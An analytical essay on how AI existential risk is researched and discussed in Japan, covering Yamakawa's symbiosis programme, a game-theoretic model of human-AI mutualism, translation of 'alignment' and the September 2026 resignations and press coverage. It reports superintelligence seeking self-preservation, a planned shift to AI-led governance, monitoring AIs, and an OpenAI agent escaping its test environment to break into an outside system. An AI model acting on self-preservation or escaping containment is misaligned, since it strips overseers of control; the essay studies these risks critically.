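### The symbiosis programme

Hiroshi Yamakawa, another ALIGN director, has built a research programme about future societies on that lesson. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, Yamakawa (2024) assumes that humans will not be able to control superintelligence as they wish. Yamakawa argues that superintelligence is likely to arrive and hard to stop, and that any superintelligence that lasts will probably seek to preserve itself. Post-Singularity Symbiosis is the study of how people could adapt and survive in that world while keeping as many of their present values as possible. Yamakawa acknowledges that development might halt or that someone might find a way to keep control, which would make the research unnecessary.

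The proposed research has three parts. The first is analysis of superintelligence, including computer simulations of how a society of AIs might develop values and estimates of when a superintelligence would stop needing humans. The second is guidance, which covers ways to influence a superintelligence, for instance by encouraging it to care about all intelligent beings. The third is human adaptation, which covers education, political systems and settlement in space.

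Some of the ideas for guidance are surprisingly hostile for a programme about coexistence. Yamakawa suggests that people might build electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable a superintelligence, or bluff about having off switches. He warns that these measures could destroy trust between people and the superintelligence. A bluff would also be hard to keep up against something much cleverer than us, especially if it had read the proposal.

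Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto presented the idea to JSAI in *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (2024), and a workshop on it followed in the United States in March 2025. That June, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025) brought the programme to a wider audience. In it, Yamakawa declares that humanity's most promising route is to let humans, AIs and other intelligences "live in symbiosis and flourish together". Early signatories included the neural-network pioneer Shunichi Amari, the American safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and Satoshi Hase, a novelist who sat on JSAI's ethics committee before it wrote Article 9.

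ALIGN's Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter now organises this work. Yamakawa (2026) wrote in *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* that the chapter would settle its mission later. Its council includes specialists in philosophy, law, neuroscience and robotics as well as AI.

The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* gives the most concrete version of the plan, from a talk by Yamakawa in July 2025:

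- **Emergent machine ethics:** methods that lead AIs to form ethical rules of their own that favour humanity.
- **An AI immune system:** a network of AIs that watches for misbehaving AIs and restrains them.
- **A mutual benefit treaty:** an international framework under which humans and AIs defend each other.
- **Resilient human organisations:** decentralised groups that AIs trust, to help move from human-led to shared and finally AI-led governance.

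The last step is hard to reconcile with the "equal coexistence" that Yamakawa called for when announcing the manifesto. Yamakawa also hopes that friendly AIs will manage nuclear weapons and other catastrophic technologies. This arrangement would make people safer only if the AIs stayed friendly, and people would have few ways to take back control of those technologies.

In *Emergent Machine Ethics* (December 2025), Yamakawa, Rafal Rzepka, Taichiro Endo and Ryutaro Ichise say they expect control to fail because human supervisors will not keep pace with AI, values that developers fix in advance will go out of date, and nobody can manage the collective behaviour of many interacting AIs.

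The argument about supervision is the strongest. Alignment does not have to fix human values permanently, because developers can design a system to keep learning what people want as their values change. The difficulty with many interacting AIs applies to symbiosis too, since an ethics that emerges from their interactions is at least as hard to predict. Yamakawa and his co-authors would also begin with familiar alignment methods, such as training an AI to imitate people or to follow written principles, but they would use these to set good starting conditions instead of keeping permanent control.

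They then want to find out when cooperative ethics is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, meaning that a few AIs that behave differently cannot spread through a population that follows it. They have not yet worked out the conditions mathematically or tested them at scale, but the field is starting to attract papers. The *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* (2026) records 23 submissions and 11 acceptances for a meeting in Singapore that January, which also covered older approaches to machine ethics.

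A related ALIGN project looks for stable arrangements between humans, ordinary AI and superintelligence. It uses collective predictive coding, a theory of how individuals with different experiences come to share concepts by communicating. Hayashi described simulations in which language models with conflicting opinions talked to each other and their opinions moved towards neutral. He suggested that when AIs were too difficult to shut down physically, people could influence populations of them through what they told them, much as in an election campaign, and he called this "cognitive warfare". It might work on today's agents, but a superintelligence would presumably be better at persuasion than its human opponents.

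### Does coexistence protect people?

One reader replied to the manifesto that people could coexist with a superintelligence only after solving alignment or control, because otherwise it would eventually do something catastrophic. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) makes a similar case mathematically. Its argument is about mutually beneficial relationships between humans and AI in general, but it can be applied to Yamakawa's programme.

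In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If the AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, humans need only a quarter of them to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that cares nothing for humans will give up that quarter only if human help is worth more to it. If it can achieve over three-quarters of its full output without humans, it does better by keeping everything. The result depends on how well the AI can manage without humans, and its overall capability makes no direct difference.

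Threats can change the outcome. In the same example, a fully independent AI would still give up the quarter if humans could otherwise destroy more than a quarter of its output. This is the logic behind Yamakawa's electromagnetic weapons. But Mohseni assumes that as the AI becomes more capable, the damage humans can do will shrink relative to its output. Once humans can neither usefully help the AI nor seriously threaten it, it will leave them as well off as before only if it cares about them.

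The model depends on the assumption that humans will lose their leverage, but Mohseni acknowledges that new tasks for people might keep appearing. Mohseni also cites the counter-argument that an AI that doesn't need humans has less reason to harm them. Yamakawa can't rely much on new tasks for people, because his own programme anticipates a time when AI no longer needs them. When an audience member asked in July 2025 what humans could offer AIs, he answered that the robustness and redundancy of biological societies could serve as a reference for them. But an AI could study those qualities without keeping eight billion people in comfort, or could need to learn from them only once.

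At the same event, Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher who has worked on shogi (Japanese chess), argued that AI could be both a tool and a partner. Shogi programs now beat every professional, yet professionals train with them and the game has thrived. This is a good example of people coexisting with a machine that outperforms them, although shogi programs don't compete with their users for resources such as land or electricity.

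Yamakawa's better answer is that the AI would have to become benevolent. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (2025), he hypothesizes that advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. In *Emergent Machine Ethics*, he and his co-authors call this outcome "a hope", say that nothing guarantees it, and want research to make it more likely.

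This concedes most of the objection. An AI with a friendly ethics of its own is aligned in the sense that matters to Mohseni, whatever the source of its ethics. The programme is therefore better understood as another route to alignment, and a fallback if control fails, than as an alternative to alignment. If the premise about control is right, a fallback with a modest chance of success is still worth studying, but it should not be a reason to relax efforts at control.

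This reading gives the AI immune system a clearer purpose. Mohseni finds that where keeping more resources helps AIs spread faster, alignment lasts only if something reliably penalises misaligned AIs. A network of monitoring AIs could impose those penalties if the monitors were themselves aligned, but it would also need a standard for judging misbehaviour. When another speaker asked how to set one in a society of AIs with different beliefs, Yamakawa said that evidence should settle disputes about facts. He said disputes about values would need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist, but did not specify those rules.

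### Machine consciousness

Kanai, the founder of Araya, approaches advanced AI through neuroscience. Takahashi's list of ALIGN projects includes *Toward a universal theory of consciousness*, a 2024 preprint by Kanai and Ippei Fujisawa. They call a theory of consciousness universal if it can determine whether any fully described physical system is conscious, even one without a brain. Most current theories are about brain functions, and it is unclear how to apply them to anything else. Kanai and Fujisawa argue that researchers could make some of these theories universal by defining their concepts mathematically.

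This work matters more for what people might owe to AI than for safety, since it is not a method for making AI obey or care about people, and a conscious AI could be as dangerous as an unconscious one. The manifesto calls for humans and AIs to protect each other's well-being, which makes sense only if AIs have well-being to protect. Yoshinori Okamoto, who works on the symbiosis programme, wrote in a comment on Yamakawa's 2024 proposal that rights for AI were an important part of achieving symbiosis. A universal theory could help to decide which systems, if any, should have rights.

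## How have arguments about existential risk been translated and received in Japan?

The argument that AI could end humanity reached Japan mostly in English. When Conjecture and Araya planned JAC2023, they found that people in Japan already discussed AI safety but paid very little attention to alignment, partly because of the language barrier.

### The word "alignment"

Japanese has no settled native word for alignment. Writers usually write the English word in katakana, the script for foreign words, as アライメント (*araimento*) or アラインメント (*arainmento*). Native words such as *seigō* (consistency) and *chōsei* (adjustment) cover only part of the meaning, and neither suggests a machine with its own goals. The katakana word means nothing to most readers, although drivers may know it as the garage term for the angle of a car's wheels.

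Both Japanese spellings of "alignment" are in use. The longer one appears in the title of *WIRED* Japan's podcast episode *人類が滅びる前にAIアラインメントという“ブレーキ”を* (2023) ("A 'Brake' Called AI Alignment, Before Humanity Perishes"). The Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review* used the shorter one in its translation of Grace Huckins's question-and-answer article *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* (2026) ("Will AI Destroy Humanity?"). The translation puts the word in quotation marks and briefly explains it.

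Participants at JAC2023 discussed the poor translation of "alignment" at length. They thought it made the idea of a "misaligned" AI harder to grasp and might slow the growth of an alignment community in Japan. The English word brings to mind two things that should line up but don't, and conveying that idea in Japanese takes a whole phrase. The community has nonetheless grown since then.

The vocabulary of the danger is much easier to follow:

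| English | Japanese | What the Japanese conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | アライメント or アラインメント | Only the sound of the English word |
| Superintelligence | 超知能 (*chōchinō*) | "Super" and "intelligence" |
| Loss of control | 暴走 (*bōsō*) | Running wild, as a runaway vehicle does |
| Human extinction | 人類滅亡 (*jinrui metsubō*) | The ruin of humankind |

Japanese journalists can therefore explain the threat without mentioning alignment, as several did in September 2026. The awkward word is probably a bigger obstacle to recruiting researchers than to warning the public. But a reader who learns only that AI may run wild will tend to think of stronger restraints, and may never hear that researchers are also trying to give AI better goals.

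Everyone at JAC2023 spoke English, but some were much more comfortable with it than others. Conjecture concluded that the conference should have had plainer language, slower speakers, slides with Japanese translations and more bilingual participants who already understood alignment. Participants also wanted an introduction to the history of the subject.

### Books, courses and translations

Books on AI risk were available in Japanese well before the conference. Nikkei published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2017, and Misuzu Shobo published Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2021. Both argue that an advanced AI with the wrong goals could be catastrophic.

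Shorter and more participatory work came later:

- **Spring 2023:** some JAC2023 participants began translating texts about alignment, and others posted about it on social media. *WIRED* Japan interviewed Kanai about the conference.
- **By mid-2024:** ALIGN and JSAI had run their contest for scenarios of a future with superintelligence.
- **July 2024:** ALIGN offered an introductory course.
- **September 2026:** *MIT Technology Review* published Japanese versions of its American articles on extinction and on calls to slow AI development.

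The contest differed from the rest because it asked people to work out a future for themselves instead of absorbing an argument from abroad.

Koskinen still thinks there is too little to read in Japanese for the many Japanese decision-makers who are willing to learn about AI risks. Since books are already available, the shortage is probably of short, current explanations that an official could read in an afternoon. Machine translation helps only people who already know what to look for.

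### What researchers made of the argument

Kanai was interested in the risks of advanced AI years before JAC2023, and also wary of how people talked about them. Kanai's slides *AIスタートアップと社会* ("AI Startups and Society", undated), prepared for the communications ministry, probably date from around 2018, because Kanai expects in them that international talks on guidelines for using AI will become livelier, and a conference at the same ministry published draft principles on that subject that year.

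Kanai gave two reasons why Araya cared about AI ethics. First, Araya wanted to develop conscious AI and eventually general-purpose AI, so it had to think about how an AI might become general and what consideration people might owe it. Second, Araya helped other companies adopt AI, and Kanai warned that useful AI could become difficult to introduce if "unsuitable" claims about an AI threat spread through society.

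The slides make plain that the warning served Araya's interests, and Kanai did not explain which claims were unsuitable. But Kanai did not dismiss the whole subject. On the next slide, Kanai asked the ministry to consider training people to work on the technical side of AI ethics and giving them a career path. One example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people value from how they behave. Kanai was therefore asking for paid careers in alignment research, under the name of AI ethics, about five years before JAC2023.

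The argument for existential risk has roughly three steps: somebody will build a superintelligence, people will be unable to control it, and it will pursue goals that are disastrous for them. Other researchers accepted the second step but rejected the third. A senior RIKEN researcher at JAC2023, for example, called controlling a superintelligence "obviously impossible" but thought that "living alongside one seems possible".

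An interviewee in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* recalled that the second step had also divided the computer scientists and legal scholars who drafted the government's AI principles. But their positions are compatible, because one is a prediction and the other a demand. Anyone who held both would have a strong reason not to build such an AI, but the group's wording was abstract enough for it to avoid that conclusion.

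The third step is therefore the main point of disagreement, and the symbiosis programme depends on it. The RIKEN researcher's remark, as Conjecture reports it, gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to tolerate people, but uncontrollability alone doesn't show that it would harm them either. Most alignment researchers would answer that only a small share of the ways an AI could behave are good for humans, so it is unlikely to behave well unless somebody deliberately works to make it do so.

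The argument did persuade some of its audience in Japan. In Conjecture's survey after JAC2023, most respondents expressed urgency and concern about alignment and wanted to direct their research towards it. They had chosen to spend a weekend on the subject, so they aren't representative of Japanese researchers in general.

### Is culture the explanation?

People often explain Japan's calm about advanced AI by its religion and popular culture. Conjecture described Japan as techno-optimistic and said people there have a strong intuition that AI will live in harmony with humans. It then gave what it considered a more nuanced explanation, that assumptions inspired by Buddhism and Shinto lead people to conclude that a superintelligence would be conscious and "aligned by default".

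There is some evidence for this. Shinto recognises spirits in natural things and objects, which may make it easier to regard a machine as a fellow being. One reader of Conjecture's report cited Frederik Schodt's book *Inside the Robot Kingdom*, which describes factories holding Shinto ceremonies to welcome new industrial robots to the team. The reader added that many *Astro Boy* stories are about civil rights for robots and that rogue robots play only a small part in them. Article 9 similarly presents AI as a member of society. Researchers in Japan also take machine consciousness seriously, which Conjecture attributed to the culture.

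Scholars call this outlook techno-animism. James Wright writes in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* that AI researchers often present it as a key difference between Japan and the West. He cites Danit Gal and Osamu Sakura as examples of this view, and Yulia Frumer and Fabio Gygi as scholars who dispute it.

There are good reasons to doubt it as the main explanation. Shinto spirits can be dangerous, and people have long tried to appease them, so believing that a machine has a spirit is no reason to assume it is friendly. *Astro Boy* has laws that restrain its robots, which would be unnecessary if the robots were safe by default. According to Wright, these laws show the influence of Asimov, an American. The legal scholars who demanded control lived in the same culture as the researchers who expected to coexist with AI.

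Culture can also be used to persuade. Wright, citing Kenji Ito, writes that people in Japan often use science-fiction images of robots to interest the public while stressing benefits over risks. If so, the image of the friendly robot partly results from enthusiasm for technology, as well as contributing to it.

Koskinen thinks Japanese culture encourages both indifference to AI risk and concern about it, because it is optimistic about technology and interested in machine consciousness but also values safety and caution. Koskinen expects that a fairly small effort could shift this balance in favour of AI safety. However, an explanation that can account for both reactions doesn't predict much.

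Several more ordinary explanations require no theory of the national mind:

- **Distance from the developers.** American and Chinese companies lead the development of the most advanced AI. Few people in Japan have colleagues who build it, and a Japanese law could not stop it.
- **Language.** Most of the debate happens in English, and its central term is opaque in Japanese.
- **Nearer problems.** Academic and political discussion has concentrated on privacy, bias, jobs and false content.
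- **Economic hopes.** The government conference's 2017 guidelines presented AI as a way to address the falling birth rate and ageing population. Officials with that hope have little reason to dwell on disaster.

The style of argument may matter too. A lawyer who helped found AI Safety Tokyo thinks abstract reasoning about a small chance of a very specific catastrophe will never catch on in Japan. The lawyer would instead start from a high chance of social disruption and argue for gathering information urgently. This approach would probably persuade more officials, but they might prepare for disruption and neglect the risk of extinction, which calls for different precautions.

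The events of September 2026 provided a rough test. If deep-rooted beliefs about friendly machines were the main obstacle, Japanese journalists should have given extinction warnings little attention or treated them as foreign pessimism. If distance and language mattered more, interest should have risen as soon as the warnings came from the people building AI and somebody translated them.

### The resignations of September 2026

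On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had left Anthropic. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and suggested a temporary ban on development. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. AFPBB News' *アンソロピックCEO、AI開発の減速呼びかけ アルトマン氏とマスク氏も同意* (2026) reported his call in Japanese the next morning and connected it to growing concern about superintelligence.

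Kanchwala reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026) that two Google DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, also announced their resignations. Chughtai worked on safety and alignment and left in July, according to the Taiwanese report *Google前研究員也發聲 警告AI恐消滅全人類* (Newtalk新聞, 2026). He warned that little time might remain to prevent AI from killing everyone, but thought people could still manage AI safely if companies coordinated.

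Japanese outlets took Coxon's warning seriously. *「AIが制御できなくなる」開発者たちが踏み始めたブレーキ* (2026) ("'AI Will Become Uncontrollable': Developers Begin to Brake"), from the national broadcaster TV Asahi, explained how AI that improves AI could advance faster than humans can supervise it. It described an OpenAI agent that had escaped a test environment in July and broken into a real outside system. TV Asahi's New York bureau chief covered the main objection, that a country which slows down may lose to its rivals, but still advocated slowing down now to buy time.

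The business press later covered these arguments. *｢AIが私たちを滅ぼす｣著名研究者の警告から始まった『AI開発減速論』の現在地* (Taniguchi, 2026), published in *Toyo Keizai*, explains the debate over slowing AI development and how rivalry between countries complicates it.

Some warnings became stronger in Japanese. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. *「超知能」ＡＩが“人類滅亡招く”* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper *Akahata*, opened by reporting a warning that superintelligence *will* bring about human extinction by then, but kept the "could" when it quoted Coxon further down. *Toyo Keizai*'s headline likewise said that AI would destroy us, while its summary said only that it might. Headlines in every language do this, but it matters here because a flat prediction is much easier to dismiss than a serious possibility, which is enough to justify precautions.

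Japanese readers could also find scepticism. In *MIT Technology Review*'s question-and-answer article, Huckins considered it unlikely that AI would kill everyone, but admitted that the pessimists' forecasts about AI's abilities and alignment had been uncomfortably accurate. The other answer ruled out extinction. The magazine also translated *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (2026), which questioned why rival companies had suddenly agreed to slow down. It argued that the hacking incidents behind the alarm involved badly trained models rather than overly clever ones, and asked whether the companies' real aim was to limit the damage to themselves.

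The suspicion about motives is reasonable. The point about training is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that attacks outsiders after its training went wrong is misaligned. A smarter model with the same fault would be more dangerous.

The coverage fits the explanations based on distance and language better than the one based on culture. It is still a weak test, because it reflects what editors thought worth publishing, and their interest may fade as the topic leaves the news.

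### The response from politicians

On 7 September, just before Coxon raised the subject, Taku Yamazoe, a Communist member of the upper house, posted that AI could run wild beyond human control, as J-CAST News (2026) reported in *AIは「人類の制御を超えて暴走しかねない」*. Yamazoe was responding to a warning from the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, and called for international rules.

The Japanese Communist Party's members of parliament then made a formal request to the government on 1 October. Their *「AI開発」に関する政府への申し入れ* (2026) ("Request to the Government on 'AI Development'") puts loss of control first among the dangers of AI. The party wants Japan to ask the United States, China and other leading developers to pause or ban work on the most advanced AI, and it wants Japan to press for an international agreement with inspections and human control. It also wants a body independent of both the government and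 AI companies to assess whether advanced AI is safe and controllable.

This request is a direct political response to the argument about catastrophic risk, and it goes further than many safety researchers would. But it comes from a small opposition party with little power to carry it out. Most of its domestic demands concern layoffs, privacy, copyright, data centres and military AI. The party also treats AI executives' warnings as proof that the danger is close. These warnings are relevant evidence, since the executives know their own systems, but the request doesn't address whether the companies might benefit from new rules.

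The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, discussed superintelligence a week later, but only the term itself. *高市早苗顶回特朗普的一句话* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reported that Donald Trump wanted everyone to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Takaichi told the lower house on 8 October that this would be difficult because government documents and academic papers already used "AI" widely. Her answer doesn't show how she rates the risk, but it does help keep the two terms separate. The special danger of superintelligence would be harder to explain if the same word also meant a customer-service chatbot.

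### Are these risks still "almost unheard of"?

Koskinen gave that description in August 2026. The Tokyo research engineer who replied was more hopeful, and said that a major newspaper had covered a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face on its front page the next day. The newspaper explained the fairly technical event and cited material from the safety debate, which the engineer took as a sign that people knew the basics.

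One front page can't show that, because it reflects an editor's expectation that readers would be interested, not how many read the article or believed it. Koskinen's claim has a similar weakness, because it is an organiser's impression and cites no poll. A poll about general worry would not settle the question either, because people can worry about losing a job or falling for a fake video without believing that AI might escape human control, and can believe that without expecting extinction. A useful survey would measure each of these views separately.

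Koskinen's description now looks out of date for people who follow the news and for at least one party in parliament, but it may still be right about most politicians and about how well the public understands the argument. The coverage also presented the danger that AI might destroy humanity mainly as a story about American researchers, American executives and competition with China. Neither TV Asahi nor *Akahata* quoted anyone from Japan's safety groups, so their audiences may not have learned that anyone in Japan was working on the problem.
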